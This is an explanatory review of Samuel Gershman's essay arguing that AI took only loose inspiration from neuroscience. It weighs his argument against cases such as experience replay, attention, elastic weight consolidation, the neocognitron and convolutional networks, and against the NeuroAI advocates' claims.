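# Samuel Gershman on what AI has learned from neuroscience

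## Gershman's essay and his general argument

Samuel Gershman's *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* is a five-page essay published in the journal *Biological Cybernetics* in February 2024. It examines the history of how neuroscience has influenced artificial intelligence (AI). Gershman concluded that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. Many researchers in both fields hold instead that discoveries about the brain drove the development of AI and will continue to do so.

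Gershman is a professor of psychology at Harvard. His laboratory studies the computational mechanisms of learning, memory, decision-making and perception, according to The Transmitter's profile *Samuel Gershman*. Some of his recent work applies ideas from AI to neuroscience, as the essay describes. For example, the Gershman Lab's *Working papers* page lists a 2026 article, written with Kazuki Irie, that applies ideas from transformers (the network design behind current language models) to neurobiology. He also belongs to Harvard's Kempner Institute, which the essay counts among the centres that philanthropists have founded to join the two fields. In a footnote, he recalls telling its directors that if they really wanted brain-inspired AI, they should limit its computing budget to the wattage of a light bulb, advice they did not follow.

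A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, a little like neurons, each of which adds up numbers from other units and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. A convolutional network is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position. Reinforcement learning is using rewards to learn which actions to take. NeuroAI is research that uses neuroscience and AI to advance each other. Its advocates hold that brain research will improve AI.

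In his essay, Gershman tests claims from three papers. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues that a better understanding of brains "could play a vital role in building intelligent machines". *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues, 2021) says that advances in neuroscience "have given rise to a new generation of in silico neural networks", meaning networks simulated on computers. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) calls neuroscience "an essential driver of progress in artificial intelligence".

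These sentences make different claims. Hassabis and colleagues make a forecast, so the history of borrowing bears on it only indirectly. Macpherson and colleagues make a milder claim than Gershman's quotation suggests, because he leaves out a clause in which they give growing computer power part of the credit. Zador and colleagues state the historical claim outright and base a call for funding on it, so their argument would suffer most if the history were wrong.

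Gershman thanks Anthony Zador, Terrence Sejnowski, Christopher Summerfield and Andrew Barto, among others, for comments on a draft. Summerfield is an author of the 2017 paper, Sejnowski of the other two, and Barto is a founder of reinforcement learning, so the essay had critical readers before it appeared. Not all of them were persuaded. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), by Zador, Fellous and colleagues including Sejnowski, opens with the statement that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience".

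### The innocent eye

Most AI researchers who look to biology say they want computational principles from it, not details of anatomy or biochemistry. Gershman's general argument starts from the difficulty that scientists can't read these principles directly from measurements. An electrode records when a cell fired, but a scientist has to decide what to compare that record with, and the decision depends on ideas the scientist already had.

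*Just looking* (Gershman, 2021) had set out this view at more length. The phrase "innocent eye" comes from the critic John Ruskin, who pointed out in 1857 that people go on seeing grass as green even when sunlight turns it yellow. Ruskin wanted painters to see flat stains of colour again, as infants do. Gershman uses the phrase for the idea that a scientist can find principles by looking at data without a prior theory. Some eminent neuroscientists have come close to holding this idea. Gershman quotes Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who wrote in 1897 that "hypotheses come and go but data remain."

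The discovery of edge detectors looks like a clear counterexample to Gershman's argument, because David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were not testing any hypothesis about edges. They had spent hours recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex without getting a response when it fired vigorously as they slid a glass slide into its slot. It took them a while to work out that the cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's moving edge. Gershman answers that they could not have discovered an edge detector without knowing about edges, and that edges are obvious to people because human perception is sensitive to them. He compares the neuroscientist to the drunk man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where the light is.

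He also thinks the label may be wrong. Hubel and Wiesel themselves noticed that some of these cells fire less when an edge extends beyond the cell's receptive field (the region of the visual scene, and the pattern in it, to which the cell responds). It is not clear why a simple edge detector would do this. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the cells' firing represents an error, the difference between the signal coming up from the eye and a prediction coming down from higher areas of the brain. If you know you are looking at the edge of a table, any one segment of that edge is easy to predict, so the error is small and the cell fires less. Their model was a small network with no built-in edge detectors. Training it to predict images produced both the response to edges and the weaker response to long edges. Gershman concludes that the principle came from thinking about the prediction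 problem and not from looking at data.

This is only a partial win for theory, because the puzzle Rao and Ballard worked on came from recordings made decades earlier, and knowing what an edge is would not have led anyone to expect it.

Gershman makes the same argument about place cells. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Gershman argues that they could not have done so without a concept of space, and that we therefore cannot tell whether space organises the hippocampus or only the perception of the people who study it. As evidence, he points out that other experimenters have found hippocampal cells that respond to things other than space, some of them before 1971. He also notes that people who record from neurons commonly set aside the ones they cannot make sense of. This seems a more serious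 worry than the one about edges, because it implies a definite bias towards reporting cells that fit familiar concepts.

### The innocent algorithm

Gershman uses the term "innocent algorithm" for the hope that software could do the looking instead, and he thinks that using software moves the problem without solving it. One of his examples is a 2015 brain-scanning study in which Sam Norman-Haignere and colleagues broke down the responses of human auditory cortex into six components without telling the algorithm what to look for. Four components followed acoustic features such as frequency and pitch, one followed speech and one followed music. Gershman says the experimenters would have had no way to tell whether the result was meaningful or garbage if the components had matched nothing they knew.

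In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested popular neuroscience methods on a device that engineers understand completely, which cannot be done with a brain. They used the MOS 6502 chip, which powered the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Another team had already photographed the chip and worked out the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors, and the resulting simulation could run old games. Jonas and Kording treated *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal, and recorded the state of every transistor while the games started up.

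They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors implement simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any game, although an analyst who saw this result might be tempted to speak of a "Donkey Kong transistor".

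Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of a few transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that those transistors had no direct connection with it. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, to find influences between parts of the chip. It got some links right, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic) on the chip's other small stores of numbers. Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components and compared these with 25 known signals inside the chip. Some components followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

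So the methods found real structure, but they did not find what a student of electrical engineering learns, which is that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using circuits built from simple logical operations. The result with the six components fits Gershman's argument especially well, because Jonas and Kording could recognise the clock only by comparing it with a list of known signals. They also remark that the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if one had a way of hypothesising it. Gershman likewise places the difficulty in forming the hypothesis.

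It is less clear how far this applies to brains. Jonas and Kording say they tested the naïve use of these methods, and would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Gershman is also cautious about the results, because other algorithms might succeed. Kording is an author of the 2023 NeuroAI paper, so he evidently does not think his study rules out learning from brains.

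### Borrowed theories and loose inspiration

If scientists must bring a theory to the brain, they have to get it from somewhere. Gershman's answer is that many of the most influential theories in neurobiology came from other fields:

- Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures how much a signal can carry, inspired models of efficient coding by neurons.
- Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into waves, inspired models of how the visual system handles coarse and fine patterns.
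- Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, inspired models in which a network recalls a memory by settling into a stable state.
- Statistical decision theory inspired models in which the brain accumulates evidence before it makes a perceptual decision.

Neuroscientists took information theory from outside biology rather than deriving it from the firing of neurons. An engineer who looks to neuroscience for principles may therefore find ideas that came from mathematicians and physicists. But the list of borrowed ideas doesn't show what neuroscience passed on. Fourier analysis, for example, can describe any signal, but mathematics alone can't establish whether the visual system does anything like it.

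Defenders of brain-inspired AI can reply that inspiration is always loose, since nobody could, or would want to, transfer every detail of a brain into a machine. Hassabis and colleagues, for example, describe biological plausibility as "a guide, not a strict requirement", and Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" the attention mechanisms in neural networks. Gershman agrees that inspiration has to be loose, but says that this "threatens to render the notion of inspiration vacuous". If any resemblance counts as inspiration, no historical evidence could count against the claim that the brain inspired AI. He adds that someone with a more substantive notion of inspiration would still have to decide which details to transfer, which he thinks is impossible without already having a computational framework.

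Hassabis and colleagues had already offered a partial answer. Following the vision scientist David Marr, they separate the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses from the physical parts that carry out the procedure, and they want to borrow only the problem and the procedure. This gives the word some meaning, because a borrowing then counts if a procedure carries over, even if the cells and chemistry do not. But it does not settle which of the brain's procedures are worth borrowing. One can guard against empty claims of borrowing by asking, in each case, what an engineer did differently because of a finding about the brain. Gershman does something close to this for convolutional networks and reinforcement learning.

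### Can theory-laden data still teach?

If Gershman's general argument works, observation alone never yields a principle. Advocates of NeuroAI need only the weaker claim that findings about the brain have sometimes changed what engineers built, which is compatible with his argument. Hubel and Wiesel needed the concept of an edge to report that a cell responds to edges, but they could not have known from the concept alone that such a cell existed. Data can help people choose among ideas they already have. That could be very useful where there are many ideas and few work, as Hassabis and colleagues suppose is true of general AI.

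Gershman conceded more than this in 2021, when he wrote that analysis algorithms "can in principle output hypotheses that no one has yet conceived". But he added that people can recognise such an output as a discovery only by linking it to what they already know. That is probably right, but people can link a pattern to existing knowledge without having known the pattern beforehand. A scientist could also test whether an unfamiliar pattern predicts new recordings before having a name for it.

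Gershman also accepted that people probably arrive at theories by learning from data, helped by strong expectations that often come from earlier theories. If so, theory and observation build on each other, and it is hard to see why discovery should be credited to theory alone. He concluded that discovery is possible "not by looking but by thinking", which is a stronger claim than his argument supports.

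The argument is stronger as advice about where the difficulty lies. If Gershman is right, larger recordings of the brain will do little for AI unless the people who study them bring computational ideas of their own. Zador and colleagues might not object, because they expect AI to keep learning from neuroscience only if enough researchers are fluent in both fields. The remaining disagreement is about what happened in particular cases, which no general argument about observation can settle.

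## The case that neuroscience has driven AI

Hassabis and colleagues suppose that, of the vast number of possible designs for a general intelligence, very few would work. The human brain is the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible, so they think it makes sense to study the brain.

They expect neuroscience to inspire new algorithms and to validate algorithms that engineers already have. For example, if an algorithm performs disappointingly but turns out to be central to the brain, they would take that as a reason to put more effort into it. Gershman accepts a weaker form of validation, which he calls convergence.

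The historical claim is more modest than it sounds. By neuroscience, Hassabis and colleagues mean every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, including psychology. This definition covers temporal-difference learning, which is the advocates' main example along with convolutional networks, and whose inventors drew more on experiments with animals than on recordings of neurons. Hassabis and colleagues also say that neuroscience has "rarely" given AI a full solution, and has more often raised useful questions and provided "initial leads". In a 2026 personal statement, Zador describes the history of AI as one of borrowing ideas from neuroscience, "squinting, and translating them into algorithms".

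Gershman would agree with much of this. He says that convolutional networks were "undoubtedly" inspired by studies of the visual system, and temporal-difference learning by studies of animal learning, though "only in a fairly weak sense". He also lists the first neural networks among the standard examples, but leaves them aside for brevity. The advocates give them more weight. Zador and colleagues start their 2026 history with Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled the neuron as a logic gate in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt, who turned that model into a learning machine.

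The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" as biology. A wrong model of the brain can still inspire a useful machine, but it is hard to credit that machine to a discovery about the brain. Keith Murray, who sides with Gershman in the blog post *The promise of NeuroAI*, regards the word "neural" in AI as a remnant of the 1940s and 1950s.

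Hassabis and colleagues also give more recent examples that Gershman does not examine. Three are specific enough to compare with what the inventors wrote.

### Experience replay

A simple reinforcement learning program learns from each experience once, in order. This wastes data, and it can make a neural network unstable because consecutive experiences are so alike. With experience replay, the program stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games at an expert level from screen pixels, depended on this method.

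Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. In these theories, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure. It then replays the activity during sleep or rest, and the neocortex, which learns more slowly, gradually learns from the replay. Hassabis and colleagues compare DQN's store of experiences to "a very primitive hippocampus".

The dates make it doubtful that this is how experience replay was invented. Long-Ji Lin described it in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1991) and again in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). The earliest statement of the memory theory that Hassabis and colleagues cite appeared in 1995. Lin's stated aim was to speed up reinforcement learning, and replay was one of his three methods, along with learning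 a model of what actions do and taking lessons from a teacher. Ideas about the hippocampus as a temporary store are older than 1995, so the dates don't rule out every influence from neuroscience on Lin, but his abstracts mention none.

Neuroscience may instead have led DeepMind to take up Lin's method. Hassabis and colleagues describe DQN as their own work, so they are well placed to know. But they also say that the memory theory began as a way to stop artificial neural networks from forgetting one task when they learn another. If so, the neuroscience idea that may have influenced DeepMind originally came from AI.

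A related method, episodic control, is a better example for the advocates. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of its surroundings does best by repeating particular actions it remembers leading to reward. A DeepMind team built a program on this principle in 2016, and in the early stages it learned much faster than deep reinforcement learning networks, as the theory predicted. The papers that Hassabis and colleagues cite in support of episodic control include one by Gershman and Nathaniel Daw.

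### Attention

Attention has mattered more than replay, because it is the core of the transformer. It began in machine translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence, compressed it into a list of numbers of fixed length, and wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the compression was a bottleneck. They let the network look back at the source sentence as it chose each new word. For word i of the translation, the network gives every source word j a weight α_ij, and the weights add up to 1. It then computes the weighted average

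c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

where h_j is the network's representation of source word j in its context. Source words with large weights have the most influence on the choice of the next word. Because the weights are graded, the usual training methods can improve them.

Hassabis and colleagues trace attention in AI to research on vision. Primates move their attention from place to place instead of processing a whole scene equally, and this inspired networks that take a series of "glimpses" of an image. They say studies of how people attend to the contents of memory inspired further work, and they count the 2014 translation system among its successes. In 2026, Zador and colleagues made the stronger claim that attention was one of several advances that each began as "a specific computational insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding".

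The inventors of attention describe its origin differently. The 2014 abstract describes only the engineering problem. In an account that the newsletter Turing Post published in December 2024, Dzmitry Bahdanau recalled taking the idea partly from translation exercises at school, when his gaze shifted back and forth between the two texts. He said that earlier papers in cognitive science had not influenced it. Yoshua Bengio, who contributed the word "attention" late in the writing, said that the group knew of older work in neuroscience and of a network that took glimpses of images, but that his own insight came from thinking about how people translate.

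So research on vision may have contributed indirectly to the transformer. But a memory of doing one's homework is not a neuroscience finding, even on the broad definition. The claim of loose inspiration in the 2023 paper, which Bengio co-wrote, seems about right, but the 2026 claim seems too strong.

### Elastic weight consolidation

When a neural network learns a second task, training changes weights that the first task depended on, and the network often loses the first skill abruptly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reduced it by making the important weights harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters to task A once the network has learned it. Training on task B then minimises

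L_B(θ) + λ Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ_i^A)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_i^A is its value after task A. Ω_i is the weight's importance to task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The method is called elastic because the penalty has the same form as the energy in a stretched spring. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that a penalty that treated all weights alike would prevent the network from learning the new task.

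The original paper supports the advocates here. Its introduction cites studies of how the neocortex protects what an animal has learned, and the paper calls its method "analogous to synaptic consolidation". In the studies, learning a skill enlarged some of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals, and the enlarged spines persisted while the animal learned other things. The animals retained the skill for months but forgot it when experimenters erased the changes.

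These findings suggested protecting some connections, but did not show how to calculate a weight's importance. Researchers have defined importance mathematically in several ways, based on how a network's error changes as its weights change. Gershman could fairly say that borrowing the idea still required a computational framework.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tested elastic weight consolidation on images of handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged or the digits rotated. The method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. It has not solved the general problem. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most deployed AI systems still do not learn from experience after training ends. Neuroscience influenced elastic weight consolidation much more clearly than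 it influenced attention, but attention has mattered far more to AI.

### Methods for studying trained networks

Neuroscience has also given AI some methods for finding out what a network has learned, a contribution that Gershman does not consider in his essay. Hassabis and colleagues call this approach "virtual brain analytics". Researchers can record the activity of single units, remove units to see what fails, or generate the image that activates a unit most strongly. They can also see and alter every part of the network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

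This contribution does not require anyone to find a principle in the brain, so Gershman's general argument does not count against it. But Jonas and Kording had the same advantages when they applied similar methods to the Atari chip, and they learned little about how it worked. Hassabis and colleagues cite that study themselves when they call for carefully designed experiments that test hypotheses. So far, these methods have probably helped people more to understand networks than to build better ones.

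### Animals as the next target

In 2023 Zador and colleagues focused mainly on what AI should borrow next, and proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. In the embodied version, a robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. Researchers would start with worms and move on to flies, fish, rodents and primates, guided by recordings of each animal's behaviour and neural activity.

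The reasoning comes from the AI pioneer Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that rests on much older skills of perception and movement. If he was right, most of the work of building general AI is in matching animals, and the step from there to human intelligence is comparatively small. Progress since 2023 has come in a different order. Zador and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that language models solve open problems in mathematics, while no robot can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Animal skills may be as hard to reproduce as Moravec thought, but machines evidently did not need them to do mathematics.

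Their argument from flexibility has also narrowed. In 2023 they pointed out that a program that beats people at the video game *Breakout* can fail when a few pixels change, because it has learned which actions go with which pixels but nothing about the objects in the game. They thought animals cope better because evolution gives them most of the skills they need, or the means to acquire them quickly. By 2026 they granted that language models had become "impressively robust" within language, and they applied the argument to areas such as driving and robotics instead.

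Energy use is a stronger argument. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a brain for about 5,700 years. The 2026 paper puts the training of a leading model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, about fifty times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it sets the energy used to train a model that many people will use against the energy used to run one brain. It also leaves out evolution, which the 2026 paper likens to a very long course of training.

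Still, the brain shows that much more efficient hardware is possible. Neurons send brief signals called spikes, and only a small fraction of them are active at any moment, whereas a transformer multiplies billions of numbers at every step. Computers also use a lot of energy moving data between memory and processor, which the brain avoids by storing and processing information in the same place. Gershman agrees that biology can be a useful guide to building such hardware, and notes that chips using spikes already need much less energy. But he says it is not yet clear which biological details matter, and that engineers usually have more convenient options.

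Critics of brain-inspired AI often say that nobody studies birds to build better planes. Zador and colleagues reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that aircraft designers aren't trying to match birds' abilities. Engineers who wanted a plane to fly through dense foliage and land gently on a branch would do well to study birds. This reply is good when AI aims to match an animal's abilities, but weaker when any method that solves the problem will do.

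### What might still be missing

The 2026 paper and an earlier report with a similar title came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. The report goes further than the 2023 paper by proposing that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Its main evidence is that all agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence for necessity, because until recently there were no candidates without bodies to observe.

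Not all the participants thought neuroscience had answers ready. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote that a real artificial intelligence would need a model of the world that includes causality, symbols and other minds. He added that neurobiologists are "still clueless" about how the human brain manages this.

Adam Marblestone, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, made a more specific proposal in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. His "hunch" is that AI researchers have neglected the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They prefer mathematically simple loss functions, such as how well a model predicts the next word. Evolution may have built many loss functions into the brain, for different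 areas and stages of development.

Marblestone draws on Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist, to explain how innate rewards could become linked to things that were absent during human evolution. In Byrnes's theory, older parts of the brain produce fixed reactions, such as flinching when something small and dark skitters towards the body. Other parts learn to predict the flinch from everything the person knows, so eventually the word "spider" alone can trigger it. The same mechanism could make a person feel shame when an important scientist disapproves of them.

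Marblestone does not claim to know how the brain learns so much from so little, and he says neuroscience needs better tools to find out. His approach fits Gershman's advice quite well, because he studies the brain with a framework from machine learning and a specific question, and the answer could still surprise engineers.

### Old examples and new money

In 2024 Zador debated the issue with Alexandre Pouget, another author of the 2023 paper, at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference they had co-founded twenty years earlier. The discussion appears in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *COSYNE 2024 Neuro-AI Panel* (2024). Zador said that every significant advance in AI except transformers had come from looking deeply at neuroscience. This exception is hard to reconcile with what he and his colleagues wrote about attention two years later. He predicted that people who had thought deeply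 about how brains solve similar problems would overcome AI's next obstacle. But he allowed that larger versions of current systems might be enough, or that engineers might find what was missing on their own.

Pouget replied that Zador's examples were forty or fifty years old, and that one would be "hard pressed" to name a modern idea from neuroscience that was influencing AI. The 2023 paper concedes that neuroscience's guidance to AI often rests on findings that are "decades old". It describes this as a missed opportunity and blames a shortage of researchers trained in both fields. It asks for new training programmes, a large shared computing platform and more basic research on the brain.

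Pouget asked whether a funder with $100 million should give it to neuroscience in the hope of starting the next wave of AI, or pay AI researchers to help neuroscience. He leaned towards the second. Zador objected that $100 million would train only one large language model. Pouget answered that he was talking about public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, not Google.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defended the long delay, saying that convolutional networks were still the state of the art in 2017, decades after the vision research behind them. This is a reasonable point about basic science, but it makes the advocates' claim hard to test, because any finding that has not yet helped AI might still do so in forty years.

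Pouget also passed on a rumour that DeepMind was "basically shutting down" its neuroscience section. Kim Stachenfeld, a research scientist there, confirmed only that neuroscience at the company was "shrinking a lot" and "not entirely dead". Many of her colleagues had moved to machine learning, and others were using AI to study the brain. She said that using AI this way was not in the spirit of the team's original aim, which was to understand the brain in order to build AI. Zador did not think such changes counted against neuroscience, because companies normally turn basic research into products and leave the research to others.

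### The forecast of 2017

Hassabis and colleagues predicted in 2017 that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" as AI closed the gap with human intelligence. Nine years later, the trend seems to have gone the other way. Most progress has come from transformers trained with ever more data and computing power. An essay in The Transmitter, *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, describes transformers as notable for how "un-brain-like" they are. At COSYNE, Stachenfeld described the mood at DeepMind as "let's scale it up", and Eva Dyer of Georgia Tech said fewer AI researchers were coming to neuroscience for help than two years before.

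The advocates have also had to revise their account of what AI lacks. In the workshop report of January 2026, Terrence Sejnowski wrote that language models had only "rudimentary reasoning abilities". By October, he, Zador and others had granted in a paper that the models were solving open problems in mathematics. Hassabis and colleagues had named planning as an area where AI would particularly need neuroscience, but there is little sign that new findings about the brain produced the models' gains.

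All this counts against the forecast but does not refute it. AI still uses reinforcement learning and neural networks, so it still relies on earlier ideas from neuroscience, and the forecast was about closing the whole gap with human intelligence. The parts of that gap where brain research still looks most promising are robotics, learning after deployment and energy use. The 2026 paper says AI will need new designs "whether the current paradigm plateaus in three years or in fifteen", so there is no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong. Its example of a machine that can clear a dinner table and wash the dishes offers a better test. When a robot can do this reliably, researchers can ask what its designers took from research on animals.

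## Where convolutional networks and reinforcement learning came from

Gershman examines convolutional networks and reinforcement learning because he thinks neuroscience contributed something specific to each, beyond the general idea of computing with neurons. He and the advocates of NeuroAI disagree about how much of the finished methods came from research on brains and animals, and much of the answer is in the original papers.

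### Simple and complex cells

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, described 45 cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They shone small spots of light on the retina and mapped where the light increased a cell's firing and where it reduced it. These regions usually lay side by side, often as a long strip with an opposing region on each flank. Light over the whole field had little effect, because the regions cancelled each other out. A bar of light at the right angle, covering only the strip, made the cell fire strongly.

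Some cells had a narrow strip with broad flanks, and others had a broad strip with narrow flanks. Many had unequal flanks, and a few seemed to have only two regions. The fields measured from about 4 to 10 degrees across. Hubel and Wiesel did not yet sort the cells into types, and they put off describing some that behaved in more complicated ways.

Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classified 233 of 303 cells as "simple" and the other 70 as "complex". The map of a simple cell's regions roughly predicts how the cell will respond to any shape, but this does not work for complex cells. One complex cell did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a horizontal slit of light almost anywhere in a field three degrees wide.

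Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle but have fields in slightly different places. An edge at that angle anywhere in the area will then excite at least one of the simple cells, and through it the complex cell. They also suggested that this arrangement might help an animal recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina. Cells that recognised shapes could take their signals from complex cells, so the animal would not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

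The two physiologists called their wiring scheme tentative, but it is still awkward for Gershman's general argument, because it is a computational idea they reached while trying to explain their recordings. They already had the problem of recognition in mind, but they do not seem to have taken the solution from engineers.

### The neocognitron

In 1975 Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network called the cognitron. It learned to recognise patterns but treated the same pattern in a new position as a different one. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, fixed this with a structure modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy.

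The neocognitron has two kinds of unit in alternating layers. S-cells, named after simple cells, each detect a feature in one small area. C-cells, named after complex cells, each take input from a group of S-cells that detect the same feature in neighbouring places, and respond if any of those S-cells responds. The next layer of S-cells detects combinations of features, such as the peak of a letter A with the two joints where the crossbar meets the sides. The network has three pairs of layers, and each pair makes it less sensitive to the pattern's position.

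The network learned without being told what the patterns were. When an S-cell responded more strongly than its rivals, the program strengthened the connections that had excited it. It then made the same change to the other S-cells in that cell's group, so the whole group detected one feature at different positions. Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether real nervous systems followed such a rule, or how they could. As indirect support, he noted that fish and amphibians that lose half of the tectum, a visual area of the brain, can regrow an orderly map of the retina on the remaining half.

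In a simulation, the network learned the digits 0 to 4 after seeing each 20 times, and it recognised them when they were shifted or somewhat distorted. It could learn all ten digits only if Fukushima adjusted its settings carefully.

Fukushima's main aim was to understand the brain. He thought it almost impossible to discover how the brain recognises patterns by physiological experiments alone, so he built a model that could do the task and hoped it would provide a clue. Gershman would probably accept this account. But Fukushima took the model's structure from physiologists, and that structure fixed a specific fault in his earlier network. This is a very clear case of an engineer doing something differently because of research on the brain.

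### What weight sharing saves

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a similar network, built at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read zip codes from US mail. It was trained by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Unlike the neocognitron, the network learned from images labeled with the correct digits.

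Its first layer shows what weight sharing does. The input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit in the middle. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels fits into this grid at 24 positions across and 24 down, which gives 576 outputs. The number of weights to learn depends on how the designers connect these outputs to the image:

- One filter shared by every position has 5 × 5 = 25 weights.
- A separate 5 by 5 filter at each position needs 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights.
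- Connecting every output to every pixel needs 576 × 784 = 451,584 weights.

These figures leave out biases, the adjustable constants that networks add to each sum. Le Cun and colleagues included one with each filter, so they counted 26 weights. Their first layer had four such filters. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate numbers to learn, and they had 9,840 training images. A single fully connected set of outputs would have had about 46 weights for every training image. With that many weights, a network can fit its training examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. Their network misread 3.4% of the digits in a separate test set.

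Le Cun and colleagues justified the design by what they knew about images. A detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others, and the distinctive features of a badly written digit may be slightly out of place. They credited weight sharing to a 1986 chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They called their alternating layers "reminiscent" of the neocognitron but cited no study of the brain. A companion paper, *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), likewise presents the constraints on the network as coming from "the task domain".

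Even the use of small local areas had more than one source. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio traced the idea to the Perceptron, Rosenblatt's learning machine, and noted that it appeared at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. By 1989, then, the cat experiments still had an influence, but it was mostly second-hand, through the alternation of detecting and pooling that came down through Fukushima.

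### A simplification or a contradiction?

Gershman argues that convolutional networks "directly contradicted the biological data" from the start, because they are built on the assumption that the receptive fields within a layer are shifted copies of one another. He cites the variety of field shapes in the 1959 paper, the range of sizes from 4 to 10 degrees, and a later finding that fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. He thinks the assumption, though false, was a great practical success because it made weight sharing possible.

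The variety of shapes is weaker evidence than it looks. A convolutional network has several filters, 24 in each layer of the neocognitron, and requires only that each one recur at every position. Cells with different shapes in the same part of the cortex are compatible with this. Contradicting it would require showing that the mixture of shapes changes from place to place, and a sample of 45 cells was too small for that. The range of sizes raises a similar difficulty, since some of the fields were near the centre of gaze and others were not. Hubel and Wiesel also warned that the outer borders were often hard to find.

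The later finding is much better evidence. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that fields in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys grow steadily with distance from the centre of gaze, unlike the filters in a network that uses one size everywhere. However, they called their paper *Uniformity of monkey striate cortex*, because they also found that the area of the scene covered by each millimetre of cortex grows at about the same rate. A block of cortex two millimetres square therefore seemed to contain everything needed to analyse its own part of the scene, wherever that part was. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, presents the result as solving the puzzle of how the cortex's repeating units could stay the same size while the fields grew.

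So the 1974 paper is evidence against identical filters across the visual scene, but it supports something like them across the surface of the cortex. It is as if the brain first enlarged the middle of the image and then applied the same operations everywhere. Later measurements fit this description less exactly. *Magnification factor and receptive field size in foveal striate cortex* reports recordings from awake monkeys, all within three degrees of the centre of gaze. Field size did not change in proportion to the area covered, and a point of light there reached more cells than one further out. *The visual field representation in striate cortex of the macaque* (1984) supports that result, but also notes anatomical evidence that the repeating units are about the same size throughout.

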